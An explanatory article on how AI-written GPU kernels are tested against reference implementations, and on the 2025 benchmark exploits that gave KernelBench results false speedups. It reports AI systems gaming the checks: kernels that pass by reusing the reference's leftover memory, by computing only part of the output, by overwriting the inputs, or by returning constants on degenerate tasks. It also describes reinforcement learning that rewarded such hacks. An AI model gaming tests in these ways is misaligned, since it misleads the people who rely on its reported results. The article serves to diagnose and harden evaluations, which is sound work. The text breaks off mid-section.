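# Checking AI-written GPU kernels for correctness after the benchmark exploits of 2025

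## How GPU kernels are run and scored

A GPU kernel is a function that runs in parallel on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the computing for modern AI. A typical kernel multiplies two matrices. Specialist engineers write kernels by hand, and language models now write them too. To test a new kernel, a program called the harness runs it and a trusted implementation, called the reference, then compares their outputs and measures which finishes sooner. In 2025, several AI systems were credited with large speedups that came partly from weaknesses in the harness, and researchers have been working on stricter checks since.

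Adding two lists of 128 numbers shows how a kernel works. An ordinary processor (CPU) would usually go through the lists in a loop. A kernel runs in many threads at once, all executing the same few lines of code. Thread i reads the i-th number from each list, adds the two and writes the sum to the i-th place in the output.

Harder kernels also need a plan for memory. A GPU has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory, and moving numbers between the two can take longer than the arithmetic. Programmers therefore "fuse" several operations into one kernel, which loads the data, does all the steps and writes back only the final result. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fused a matrix multiplication, a division, a sum and a scaling. It ran 2.6 times as fast as the same four steps in PyTorch, the open-source library in which many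 researchers write their models.

### Why faster kernels are worth money

A deployed model calls the same kernels repeatedly, so a faster kernel lowers hardware and electricity costs on every call. *KernelBench*, the Scaling Intelligence Lab post that announced the benchmark, cites an estimate that ChatGPT alone used more than half a million kilowatt-hours a day. That estimate is rough and now old, but saving 5 percent of it would come to 25,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Kernel quality also affects research, since a new model design can look slow merely because nobody has written good kernels for it, while the kernels for an older design have been tuned for years.

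Good kernels take a long time to appear. FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), came out in 2022, five years after the Transformer. Ouyang and colleagues report that moving it to NVIDIA's Hopper chips took until two years after the chips' release, and that its second version had 47 percent lower hardware utilization on Hopper than on the previous generation. Few teams have the staff to tune every operation for every input size, number format and chip, and PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* calls this shortage a bottleneck in deploying models.

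Kernel writing also suits AI systems unusually well, because a computer can score the result in a few seconds on a GPU. A system can therefore write a hundred versions and keep the best, revise its kernel in response to error messages, or train on the score directly. Ouyang and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts and revision help on tasks that combine several operations. DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch on 4 percent of these tasks with one attempt each, and on 37 percent with a hundred. DeepSeek-R1 went from 36 to 72 percent when it could revise its kernel over ten rounds with feedback on errors and running time. But all this searching favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it is good engineering.

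### One KernelBench evaluation, step by step

AI developers made most of the 2025 claims on KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark with 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a good programmer could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete model architectures. Each task is a short PyTorch program, and the AI system has to return a faster program that does the same thing.

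In the original version an evaluation went like this:

1. The harness loads the reference, a PyTorch class with the name `Model`, and the submission, a class with the name `ModelNew`. The submission contains more than the kernel. It also includes the ordinary code that compiles the kernel, sets aside memory for the output and starts the work.
2. A function in the task file draws random input tensors (a tensor is an array of numbers). Their shape never changes. One Level 1 task, for example, always multiplies a matrix of 256 by 131,072 entries with one of 131,072 by 256, and only the values in them vary.
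3. The harness runs both versions on the same inputs.
4. It checks that the outputs have the same shape and that their values agree within a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as correct. KernelBench set this at 0.01, both as an absolute and as a relative difference.
5. It does this for five sets of random inputs. The kernel has to match on all five.
6. For the timing, it runs each version three times as a warm-up, so that one-off start-up costs stay out of the result, and then 100 times with the clock on. It takes the mean of the 100.
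7. It divides the reference's mean time by the new kernel's mean time. The result is the speedup: 2 milliseconds against 1 millisecond gives 2x.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the running time over 100 runs stayed below 3 percent of the mean, so random noise cannot explain a speedup of 2x or more.

Some very large speedups are legitimate, because speedup is measured only against the reference, which can be inefficient. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its main diagonal. The reference builds the whole diagonal matrix and then performs a full multiplication, which took 2.83 milliseconds on the NVIDIA L40S chip that the researchers used. Several models produced kernels that get the same result by multiplying each row by one number. One such kernel took 0.221 milliseconds, a speedup of nearly 13x.

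To rank AI systems, Ouyang and colleagues defined fast_p, the share of tasks on which a system's kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch's. So fast_1 is the share of tasks with a correct kernel that beats PyTorch, and fast_0 is the share with a correct kernel at any speed. With one attempt per task, the best models in February 2025 beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of tasks on average. That figure is long out of date. KernelFalcon, a system of cooperating AI agents, has produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks, according to PyTorch's account.

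Comparison with a reference is common beyond this benchmark. UK AISI's *KernelBench*, a version that the British government's AI Security Institute maintains, still defaults to five correctness trials and 100 timing trials. The benchmarking tool in Hugging Face's *Kernels documentation* also compares a kernel's output with a reference, with an absolute tolerance of 0.01, and then reports the speedup. The method is appealing because the reference computes the right answer for any input, so nobody has to write it down.

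### Asynchronous calls, streams and recycled memory

Running and timing two programs is complicated on a GPU because the CPU and the GPU work at the same time and PyTorch manages memory in a way that most users never see.

A call to the GPU normally returns before the work is done. The CPU puts the job in a queue and goes on to its next line of code, perhaps before the GPU has started. *A guide to PyTorch's CUDA Caching Allocator* (2022) explains that Python is slow, and letting the CPU run ahead hides Python's delays while the GPU does its longer computations. Most programs don't have to account for this, since PyTorch makes the CPU wait when it copies a result back from the GPU.

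Timing a kernel is difficult because the CPU doesn't wait for the GPU to finish. If a program reads the CPU's clock, starts a kernel that needs 5 milliseconds and immediately reads the clock again, it may measure only the few microseconds it took to queue the job. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* (2017) gives two remedies. The program can make the CPU wait until the GPU has finished (a synchronization) before reading the clock, or it can place markers called CUDA events in the queue before and after the work, as KernelBench did. The GPU records the time as it reaches each marker, and the difference is the running time.

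This queue is called a stream. The GPU runs the jobs within a stream in order, but a program can open more streams, and jobs in different streams can run at the same time and in any relative order unless the program makes one stream wait for another. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, a program fills a tensor with random numbers in the default stream and adds them up in a second stream. The addition may begin before the tensor is full, which makes the sum wrong. The program can prevent this with one extra line that makes the second stream wait for the first. An event marks a point in one particular stream.

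PyTorch avoids returning memory to the GPU's driver because doing so forces the CPU and GPU to synchronize, which is slow. Instead, it requests large segments from the driver and cuts them into blocks as tensors need them. When a program deletes a tensor, the block goes back to PyTorch's own cache, and the next tensor of a suitable size can reuse it. PyTorch's *When does fragmentation occur in the CUDA caching allocator?* (2026) explains that if a free block is larger than the request, PyTorch uses the front part and keeps the rest as a new free block.

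The cache keeps blocks separate by stream, as NVIDIA's *Memory Issues* notes. Within a stream, PyTorch can reuse a block immediately, even if the GPU hasn't finished with the old tensor. An answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Why GPU memory allocations are associated with the cuda stream?* explains that this is safe because the stream runs its jobs in order, so the next job to use the block starts only after the earlier ones finish.

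Nothing in this process wipes the block. A programmer who wants a clean tensor can create one filled with zeros, as the sample kernels in the KernelBench paper do. It is quicker to create an "empty" tensor, which PyTorch's *torch.empty* defines as one with uninitialized data, in practice whatever numbers the block held before. For example, a result of 128 single-precision numbers fills 512 bytes. If a program deletes that result and then creates an empty tensor of the same size, the new tensor may well occupy the same 512 bytes, with the old result still in them. This memory reuse is normally harmless because a working kernel overwrites every number before anyone reads it. PyTorch can fill empty tensors with a "not a number" marker, but only in a deterministic mode. According to PyTorch's *torch.utils.deterministic* (2023), the filling slows the program.

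### Rounding and the comparison rule

Two correct kernels can get different totals from the same numbers if they add them in a different order, because computers round after each addition. KernelBench states its tasks in single precision (FP32), a format that keeps 24 binary digits of each number. FP32 can hold every whole number up to 16,777,216, but just above that it can hold only the even ones. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 should give 16,777,217, but the result is rounded back down to 16,777,216. Adding a second 1 gives 16,777,216 again. If the two 1s are added together first, the total is 16,777,218.

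This happens routinely in kernels, because splitting a long sum among threads changes the order of addition. In the large matrix task above, each output entry is a sum of 131,072 products. A new kernel will probably split that sum differently from the reference, and neither total is exact. A harness that required identical digits would therefore reject good kernels.

Number formats are a second source of difference. On recent NVIDIA chips, a kernel can round its inputs to a shorter format, TF32, before it multiplies. In PyTorch's test on an A100 chip, a large matrix multiplication took 0.016 seconds with TF32 and 0.11 seconds in full FP32. TF32 raised the largest error from about 0.004 percent to about 0.2 percent of the average output. Whether the faster speed justifies the larger error depends on what the kernel is for. Ouyang and colleagues accept lower-precision solutions in their benchmark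 if the results stay within the tolerance.

The usual way to apply a tolerance is a PyTorch function, and PyTorch's *torch.allclose* gives its rule. For each pair of numbers a and b in the two outputs, it requires

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol is the relative tolerance. KernelBench sets both to 0.01. If the reference value b is 2.00, the permitted difference is 0.01 + 0.01 × 2.00 = 0.03, so a kernel that returns 2.02 passes and one that returns 2.04 fails. The relative term makes the permitted difference grow with the size of the values, as rounding errors tend to do. The absolute term matters for values near zero, where a purely relative rule would permit almost no difference. A kernel is rejected if even one element of its output fails, and a 256 by 256 output has 65,536 elements.

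KernelBench's setting is looser than the function's defaults, which are 1e-5 for rtol and 1e-8 for atol. The Scaling Intelligence Lab itself called the threshold generous and said it wanted to allow for changes in precision and different algorithms.

### What five random inputs can establish

A test like this checks a kernel only on the inputs that the harness tries, so it cannot show that the kernel is correct on others. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs always agree. Even a single task with fixed shapes has too many possible inputs to test them all. Adding two lists of 128 numbers, for example, involves 256 inputs of 32 bits each, or 2^8192 possible combinations.

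They chose five sets of inputs as a compromise between speed and the ability to catch errors, and tested that choice on 100 generated kernels. Of these, 17 failed to compile, 10 crashed and 4 returned an output of the wrong shape. They checked the output values of the remaining 69, once with five sets of inputs and once with 100. Fifty kernels matched every time in both tests and 19 never matched in either, so the extra 95 sets of inputs did not change any kernel's result.

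That is decent evidence that five inputs are enough to catch ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong index or a missing term, which make the output wrong for any input. It is much weaker evidence about rare errors. A kernel that fails on 10 percent of random inputs has a 59 percent chance of passing five independent trials (0.9 to the fifth power), and one that fails on 1 percent has a 95 percent chance. The second kernel would pass even a hundred trials more than a third of the time.

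These odds apply only if the test can generate inputs on which the kernel fails. The harness drew input values from the task's own random generator and always used the same shape. The benchmark's makers fixed the shape deliberately because they wanted fast specialized kernels rather than general ones. A kernel that fails only on a matrix with one more row, or on values far larger than the generator produces, will pass no matter how many times the harness repeats the test.

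## February 2025: kernels that returned the reference's own output

The first widely noticed failure of this kind of test involved an error that no number of random inputs would have exposed. On 20 February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and improve kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its chips. The company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch on common operations (quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 401*). Within a day, outside users reran some of the kernels and could not reproduce the speedups, and by 22 February the company had apologised.

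### What Sakana AI claimed

The typical speedups in the company's paper were much smaller than the headline, which described a few exceptional tasks. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x on all 250. The project page advertised speedups of up to 381x for instance normalization, which rescales each channel of each image, and up to 147x for multiplying two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

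A large speedup alone doesn't prove that a kernel exploited the benchmark. Lange and colleagues also reported a 57x speedup for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, a task where nearly all of the reference's computation is unnecessary.

The 147x is harder to explain. The product of two lower triangular matrices needs only about a sixth of the multiplications in a full matrix product, because the rest involve a zero. A kernel that skipped those and was otherwise as efficient as PyTorch's would be about 6x faster. Combining this with the roughly sevenfold gain that PyTorch measured for the shorter TF32 format might bring the total to about 40x. Lange and colleagues found matrix multiplication hard to speed up, because PyTorch already calls heavily tuned code for it. On this same triangular task, the best kernels from different versions of their system ranged from 0.44x to 4.41x. The 147x result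 was 33 times better than the best of those and needed an explanation before publication.

The system's design also made a false pass unusually harmful. It first had a language model translate each PyTorch task into a working CUDA kernel, then improved that kernel over ten generations of four candidates each, for about $15 per kernel in model fees. The prompts for new candidates included up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest. If a broken kernel passed with a huge speedup, the prompts would present it as the best example to build on. The system also archived successful kernels and could include them in prompts for similar tasks, so an error could spread from one task to another.

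### How the error came to light

Sakana AI released a dataset with the code of 30,615 kernels alongside the paper, so outsiders could test its claims quickly. Its harness had marked 17,481 of the kernels as correct. When outside users ran one kernel with a claimed speedup of 150x, probably the triangular one, it was about three times slower than PyTorch. The two measurements differ by a factor of about 450, which is far too large to be explained by noise or different hardware.

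Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, a wiki page that collects reactions to the release, preserves the company's reply. In it, the company credited the user main_horse and explained that the system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The system could also exploit separate flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had tightened its harness and would revise its results, and wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers."

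It is still unclear how many kernels were affected. Sakana AI wrote of "a number of cases" in its statement and "a small percentage of cases" in the paper, but gave no count in either. The paper carries the launch date but thanks main_horse, so the company must have amended it afterwards. The amended abstract still includes the 186 tasks and the 1.52x median. The median is probably sounder than the headline, since a few absurd values barely move a median. But a broken kernel can also have an unremarkable measured speedup of 2x, and the paper doesn't show how many of the 186 did. Sakana AI later replaced the announcement on its website with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduces a stricter benchmark.

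METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had described the same problem six days before the launch. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had run its own kernel-writing agent on KernelBench, with up to 300 attempts per task. Its staff checked the winning solutions by hand and threw out one that was "way too fast". They believed that its output tensor had landed in the memory that held the reference's correct answer. Lange and colleagues cite METR's work. According to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana AI had even discarded some early results of its own because they reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. This makes it hard to accept one Scrapbox commenter's argument that nobody could have detected the flaw except in hindsight, though the commenter's other claim, that the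 flaw was unintended, is plausible.

### How a kernel can pass without computing anything

The exploit works because a new tensor can get a deleted tensor's memory with the old numbers still in it. Suppose the task is to double four numbers, and the input is [3, 1, 4, 2].

1. The harness runs the reference. PyTorch sets aside a block of GPU memory, which we can call block P, and the reference writes [6, 2, 8, 4] into it.
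2. The harness saves a copy of this answer elsewhere for the comparison and deletes the original tensor. Block P is now free, but it still contains [6, 2, 8, 4].
3. The submission creates an empty tensor for its own output. The size is the same, so PyTorch hands it block P.
4. The submission starts its kernel. The kernel has a bug and writes nothing.
5. The submission returns its output tensor, which contains [6, 2, 8, 4].
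6. The harness compares this with the saved copy. The difference is exactly zero, and the kernel passes.

The kernel is also very fast, because starting a kernel that does nothing takes only microseconds. The harness measures that time accurately, but the kernel does no useful work. By the summer, Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's makers, listed kernels that do nothing and rely on memory reuse among the common ways to cheat.

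If the harness kept the reference's output tensor until the comparison, instead of saving a copy in step 2, block P would stay occupied and the submission would get a different block. Even then, an intermediate result may leave the correct answer in freed memory. KernelBench's reference for the triangular task multiplies the two matrices and then sets everything above the diagonal to zero. The product of two lower triangular matrices is already lower triangular, so the second step changes no values, but it writes its result to a new block and frees the old one. The old block has the right size and still holds the complete correct answer, and the next empty tensor may get that block.

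This can happen even when the model is not trying to cheat. A language model can write an ordinary bug, such as starting too few threads, in code that looks like a sincere attempt. The search produces many kernels, the harness wrongly passes some of the broken ones, and those rank highest because they skip the work. Creating the output as an empty tensor is not a sign of bad faith either. Many good kernels do it, as does the sample solution that METR published for finding the position of the smallest value in each column.

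### Why more random inputs would not have helped

KernelBench draws new inputs for each of its five correctness trials, but this doesn't catch a kernel that returns the reference's leftover answer, because the reference runs again in every trial. If the second input is [5, 0, 7, 1], the reference writes [10, 0, 14, 2] into its block of memory just before the submission starts, and the submission returns that new answer.

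Running more trials helps catch an ordinary rare error, but not a kernel that returns the reference's latest output. That kernel passes every trial as long as PyTorch keeps allocating it the same memory block. Lange and colleagues write that they had checked the accuracy of their top kernels over a range of inputs. If those checks ran the reference and the kernel in the same order, they could not have caught this problem.

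A stricter tolerance would not have caught these kernels either, because their output matches the reference exactly. For some tasks, an exact match is itself a warning sign. A new kernel for a large matrix multiplication will normally differ from PyTorch's in the last digits because of rounding, so if every entry of a 4096 by 4096 output matches exactly, someone should check where the output came from. An exact match is not suspicious for simple operations such as doubling, where every correct kernel gives identical results.

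### Kernels that compute part of the output

A more awkward version came up in the training of Kevin, a model from Stanford and Cognition AI that writes CUDA kernels. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) found that the tested kernel reused the output tensor of the reference, which had run immediately before it. A kernel could therefore calculate part of the output correctly, leave the rest alone and still pass.

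A small mistake can cause this. CUDA programs start threads in groups. Suppose an output has 1,000 elements, each thread computes one element, and each group has 256 threads. The program needs four groups, or 1,024 threads. If the code rounds down instead of up, it starts three groups, or 768 threads, and nothing computes the last 232 elements. In a leaky harness those elements already hold the reference's values, but in real use they would hold whatever some unrelated tensor had left there.

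Such a kernel is harder to spot than an empty one because its code contains real arithmetic, it computes most of the output itself, and its speedup can look believable. A reviewer who investigates only speedups above 50x would not read its code.

Baronio and colleagues had a particular reason to worry, because they were using the scores to train a model. Kevin learned by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward. An incorrect kernel got a score of 0, and a correct one got

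0.3 + (PyTorch's running time / the kernel's running time)

If PyTorch takes 4 milliseconds on a task, a correct kernel that also takes 4 milliseconds scores 1.3. A kernel that computes a quarter of the output in 1 millisecond, and passes because the rest is left over from the reference's output, scores 4.3. Training on these scores would teach the model to leave work out. The effect is worst on hard tasks. The researchers point out about reward hacking in general that when a model can't yet write correct kernels, the hacked ones are likely to be the only ones rewarded, and training reinforces them disproportionately.

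Their evaluation already used random inputs. They fixed the problem by running the tested kernel before the reference, and added rules about what submitted code may contain. After training under these conditions, Kevin reached a mean speedup of 1.10x on 100 unseen tasks, with 16 parallel attempts of eight rounds each. This result is not directly comparable with Sakana AI's figures because the tasks, models and rules all differed.

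### Running the new kernel first

Running the submission before the reference works because the reference has not yet processed the current input, so it cannot have left the final output or any intermediate results on the GPU. In the doubling example, the submission now gets a block of memory containing unrelated old numbers, so the comparison fails if its kernel writes nothing.

Outside users did the same thing to diagnose the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels. A correct kernel gives the right answer whether it runs before or after the reference. If a kernel passes when it runs second but fails when it runs first, on the same inputs, its result depends on something the reference left behind.

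Fresh inputs matter again once the order has changed. In the second trial, a free block may still hold the reference's answer from the first. A kernel that returns that leftover, [6, 2, 8, 4], will fail when the correct answer is [10, 0, 14, 2], but it would pass if the harness used the same input twice. It could also pass if the harness runs the reference earlier, for example to measure its speed, and then repeats those inputs in the correctness test. Leftovers also remain a problem on tasks whose correct output hardly changes from one input to the next.

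### Giving each program its own inputs

Running the submission first also creates a new vulnerability. In a simple harness, both programs receive the same input tensors, and nothing prevents a kernel from writing to them. A submission that runs first can therefore change the inputs before the reference uses them to compute its output.

In the doubling task, a kernel could overwrite the input [3, 1, 4, 2] with [0, 0, 0, 0] and return four zeros. The reference then doubles the overwritten input and also gets four zeros, so the outputs match exactly. Testing with a new random input doesn't expose this cheat either, because the kernel overwrites that input too. The trick works for any operation that turns zeros into zeros, including matrix multiplication. If the operation also adds a constant, as many neural network layers do, the kernel only has to return that constant. Filling two large matrices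 with zeros is much faster than multiplying them, so the cheat would also produce a large speedup.

Sharing inputs can also make the harness reject a correct kernel. Some programs save memory by writing their result over the input. A kernel that did this would leave [6, 2, 8, 4] in the input tensor, and the reference would double those values again to [12, 4, 16, 8], so the two outputs would not match.

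The harness can prevent this by making a separate copy of the inputs for each program before either runs. It has to wait for the copying to finish, since a kernel in another stream could otherwise change the original during the copy. If the two programs share model weights, those need separate copies too. Copying takes little time. In KernelBench's 256 by 131,072 matrix task, the two inputs take up about 268 megabytes. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes per second at its peak, so reading and writing them takes around 0.16 milliseconds, and the harness can do it outside the timed part.

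Separate copies protect the comparison, but they also hide any damage a kernel does to its inputs, which a later step in a real model may still need. A good harness therefore also checks, after the kernel finishes, that the kernel's copy of the inputs is unchanged, unless the task allows the kernel to overwrite them.

### Clearing or holding on to memory

Another approach keeps the order the same, but the harness can fill the reference's old output block with NaN ("not a number") before the submission starts. Any element that the kernel fails to write will then still be NaN at the comparison. That element fails the tolerance check, because the difference between NaN and any number is NaN, which is never smaller than the tolerance. A single missing element fails the kernel, so the method is very good at catching kernels that write only part of their output.

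Zero is a poor choice of marker because it is often the right answer. The common operation ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and about half of a typical random input is negative. A kernel that did nothing would get about half of the output right, and one that handled only the positive numbers would pass. Integer outputs can't hold NaN, so the harness needs to use a value that can't be a correct answer, such as −1 for a task that returns positions in a list.

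The submission determines when its output tensor is created, and PyTorch determines which memory block it gets. Wiping the reference's final output doesn't wipe the intermediate results. In the triangular task, the freed intermediate block would still hold the full answer. PyTorch's deterministic mode is more thorough because it fills every empty tensor, but it is too slow to use during timing, so it belongs only in the correctness test. A submission that runs in the same process could also switch the mode off, or get its memory directly from NVIDIA's driver.

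A harness can instead keep the reference's output tensor until after the comparison, which prevents PyTorch from reusing that block for another tensor. This stops the simplest form of the exploit, and the only overhead is memory. Like wiping the final output, though, it doesn't protect the intermediate blocks, which PyTorch can still reuse.

Emptying PyTorch's cache is an incomplete fix because it returns free blocks to the driver without guaranteeing that they are erased. The startup Wafer added this step between timing runs in January 2026, after a kernel with a claimed 104x speedup had passed its tests while reading garbage from memory. Wafer describes the step only as a way to reduce the chance that old data hides the fault. Its main defence was to run the kernel repeatedly on the same input and require bit-identical results. That caught Wafer's bug, where the garbage changed from run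 to run. It would not reliably catch memory reuse, because a kernel that picks up the same leftover answer every time also produces identical results.

### Separate processes

The most thorough way to separate the reference from the submission is to run them in different processes, each with its own PyTorch memory cache. Both processes use identical inputs and save their outputs to files, which the harness then compares. The submission can't reach the reference's tensors through PyTorch, whichever runs first, and can't change the reference's inputs.

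Many systems that advertise isolation provide less than this. The company Union.ai, in *Why untrusted kernel evaluation needs process isolation and how we built it*, describes running each kernel's evaluation in a sandbox without network access, so that a crash can't disturb the next kernel. A companion post, *Painless reproducible evaluation of LLM generated GPU kernels*, claims that results don't depend on ordering or shared state. It reports that evaluating 1,000 kernels took an hour on four L40S chips, or about 14 seconds of GPU time per kernel, which is practical. But the sample code starts one evaluation program inside the sandbox and gives it the kernel to test. If that program also runs the reference, the kernel and the reference still share a memory cache, and the sandbox only protects kernels from one another.

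The Kevin team (Baronio and colleagues) ran its evaluation in a sandbox so that a kernel with an illegal memory access could not crash the training run. The team still had to run the reference after the generated kernel to keep the kernel from returning the reference's output.

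## Spring and summer 2025: tasks that could be passed without doing the work

Separating the two programs protects the comparison, but it doesn't help if a task has the same answer for almost any input, because a kernel can return that answer without computing it. In 2025, METR, Sakana AI and KernelBench's developers all searched the benchmark for compromised tasks, which a system can pass, or show a huge speedup on, without good kernel work. Their counts differed widely, mainly because they disagreed about whether leaving out unnecessary work is cheating.

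### Tasks with a constant answer

Softmax, a common operation in neural networks, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the total:

softmax(x)_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_n))

For the list [1, 2, 3], the shares are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the list has only one number, x, the formula is e^x / e^x, which is always 1.

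KernelBench's Level 2 task 13 is such a case. The reference starts with a three-dimensional transposed convolution, a compute-heavy operation that spreads each input number over a neighbourhood of output positions. It then averages over the channels, which leaves a single number at each position, adds a bias and takes the softmax of that number. Finally, it applies tanh and multiplies by a scaling factor. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so every element of the output is tanh(1), about 0.76, times the scaling factor, regardless of the convolution's result.

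*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which Sakana AI published in September 2025, includes a kernel that the company's system wrote for this task. The code has all the loops for the convolution and the averaging, but it ignores their result and writes tanh(1) times the scaling factor. A comment in the code notes that the softmax of a single value is always 1.0. Compilers normally delete calculations whose results are unused, which probably explains the measured 123.6x speedup. Someone skimming the code could mistake it for a full implementation. The kernel gives the right answer for any finite input, so testing it with more random inputs or a stricter tolerance would not expose the problem.

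*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of KernelBench functions whose output doesn't change with the random test inputs. One is the mean of a softmax. The n outputs of a softmax add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n, and [1, 2, 3] and [5, 0, −2] both give one third. The other is relu(x − 2). If every input lies between 0 and 1, then x − 2 is always negative and ReLU turns it into zero. An input of 3 would give 1, so a harness can catch a kernel that only returns zeros by testing a wider range of values. The mean of a softmax stays the same for any ordinary inputs, so that task itself has to change.

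Some tasks always give zero. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found three in Level 2:

- Task 80 takes the largest value in each row and then subtracts the mean of what is left in the row. Only one number is left, so the row [3, 9, 4] becomes 9 and then 9 − 9 = 0. The last step, an activation function called GELU, turns 0 into 0.
- Task 83 replaces every positive number with 0, and afterwards every negative number with 0.
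- Task 23 applies GroupNorm, which shifts each group of values so that its mean is 0, and then takes the mean of everything.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified all three and returned zeros, which gave speedups of 34x, 235x and 71x respectively. On the other 97 Level 2 tasks, its kernels beat PyTorch about 65 percent of the time, but some of the rest were so slow that the geometric mean speedup (an average in which a 2x and a 0.5x cancel out) was only 0.85x. Adding these three tasks would raise the mean to about 0.98x.

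Task 23 is less clear-cut than the other two. GroupNorm also multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. PyTorch starts these at 1 and 0, which makes the final mean zero. Training changes them, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that the output is zero whatever the weights isn't true of a trained layer. A kernel that returns zeros passes the benchmark but could give wrong results in a trained model.

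### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

A task's correct output can depend on the input and still be so close to zero that a kernel passes by returning zero. KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01 allows this wherever the correct value lies between about −0.01 and 0.01.

The outputs of a softmax over 16,384 numbers add up to 1, so they average 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. If the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the largest input is typically around 4, and even its output is only about 0.002. Every output is well below the tolerance, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

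Wafer's broken kernel, the one that read garbage from memory, passed the same way. Its task ended in a softmax over 16,384 classes, so the correct values were near 0.00006. Wafer's tolerance of 0.001 was ten times stricter than KernelBench's, but it was still much larger than those values, so garbage outputs could still pass.

Tasks that compute long products have a similar problem. About two thirds of the numbers from a standard normal distribution lie between −1 and 1, so a product of several hundred of them is nearly always too small for single precision and rounds to zero. Sakana AI flagged a task in KernelBench's Level 1 that multiplied numbers along one dimension of a tensor, because its outputs were tiny and hardly varied. Tightening the tolerance can fix the softmax task, but not a task whose correct answer rounds to zero.

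### METR's review of the benchmark

METR had noticed these problems by February, when it measured its own kernel-writing agent. According to Scaling Intelligence Lab, METR's quality filters removed 43 of the 250 tasks, about one in six. They covered:

- outputs within about 0.01 of zero
- outputs that hardly changed from one random seed to another
- outputs that were uniform along a whole axis, for example with every row the same, so that a kernel could compute one row and copy it
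- formulas that reduce to a constant, such as the mean of a softmax
- recurrent networks that carried their hidden state over from one call to the next.

The recurrent networks had a different fault. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of it, called the hidden state. If the reference stores that state between calls, the same input can produce different outputs on the first and second calls. A correct kernel may then fail, depending on how many times the harness has already run the reference.

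The AI CUDA Engineer's headline results, published later that month, still covered all 250 tasks.

### From 3.13x to 1.49x

By September Sakana AI had turned METR's ideas into filters with explicit thresholds and applied them to the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. It excluded a task if all the outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, if their standard deviation was below 0.01 across different weights and inputs, if they were too uniform along an axis, or if a different random input changed the outputs by less than 0.01. It also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to find tasks where the reference was inefficient or did redundant work.

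The company then rechecked its own results. Its latest system had averaged a speedup of 3.13x on the 200 tasks. Without the compromised tasks, the average was 1.49x.

A few extreme values account for a good part of this drop. If 3.13x is a plain mean over 200 tasks, the softmax kernel alone contributes 123.6/200, or 0.62. The 51x speedup of a kernel that multiplies by a diagonal matrix adds another 0.26.

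The paper on robust-kbench, Sakana AI's new benchmark, attributes the high average largely to exploited loopholes. Its tables don't quite show that. They list nearly 90 of the 200 tasks as compromised, but about 60 of those are listed only because the language model labelled the reference inefficient, and their outputs passed all four numerical tests. The 1.49x is therefore a fair estimate of the speedup on tasks that no filter flagged, but not all of the speedup above that was necessarily fake.

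Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues at Intel (2026) make a similar objection in *KernelFoundry*. They used Sakana AI's task selection to keep their results comparable, but thought it was too strict. When they looked more closely, they found that some of the language model's judgements were wrong. They also saw no problems with kernels for tasks that failed the axis test, and point out that an output with only two elements along an axis can easily have a low spread there. Applying only the tests for range, spread and dependence on the input would have kept 223 of the 250 tasks.

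The filter excluded Level 1 task 88, which computes GELU from a formula with several steps. PyTorch runs these as seven separate kernels, each of which reads its data from slow memory and writes it back. Sakana AI's table lists the task as having an inefficient baseline. Zhang and colleagues use it as their example of a genuine optimization, in which GPT-5.5 fused the seven kernels into one that ran 8.5 times as fast and stayed correct on every input distribution they tried. Fusing operations is one of the main skills KernelBench is meant to measure, so excluding a task because it rewards fusion seems like a mistake.

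The filters may also have missed some flaws. The table lists task 83 only for its inefficient baseline, although the task's output is always zero. An all-zero output should also have failed the tests for spread and dependence on the input, and the paper doesn't explain why it passed them.

Sakana AI's longer-term response was robust-kbench, which takes its tasks from real models such as ResNet and Llama and tests kernels with several sets of weights and input shapes. On these tasks, the company's system sped up the forward pass (computing a model's output, as opposed to the gradients needed for training) by at most 2.5x, which is far below 123.6x and much closer to what a skilled engineer might expect.

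### The diagonal matrix dispute

KernelBench's reference builds the whole diagonal matrix, while the disputed 51x kernel only scales each row of the other matrix by the matching diagonal entry. If the diagonal is [2, 5], the rows [1, 3] and [4, 0] become [2, 6] and [20, 0].

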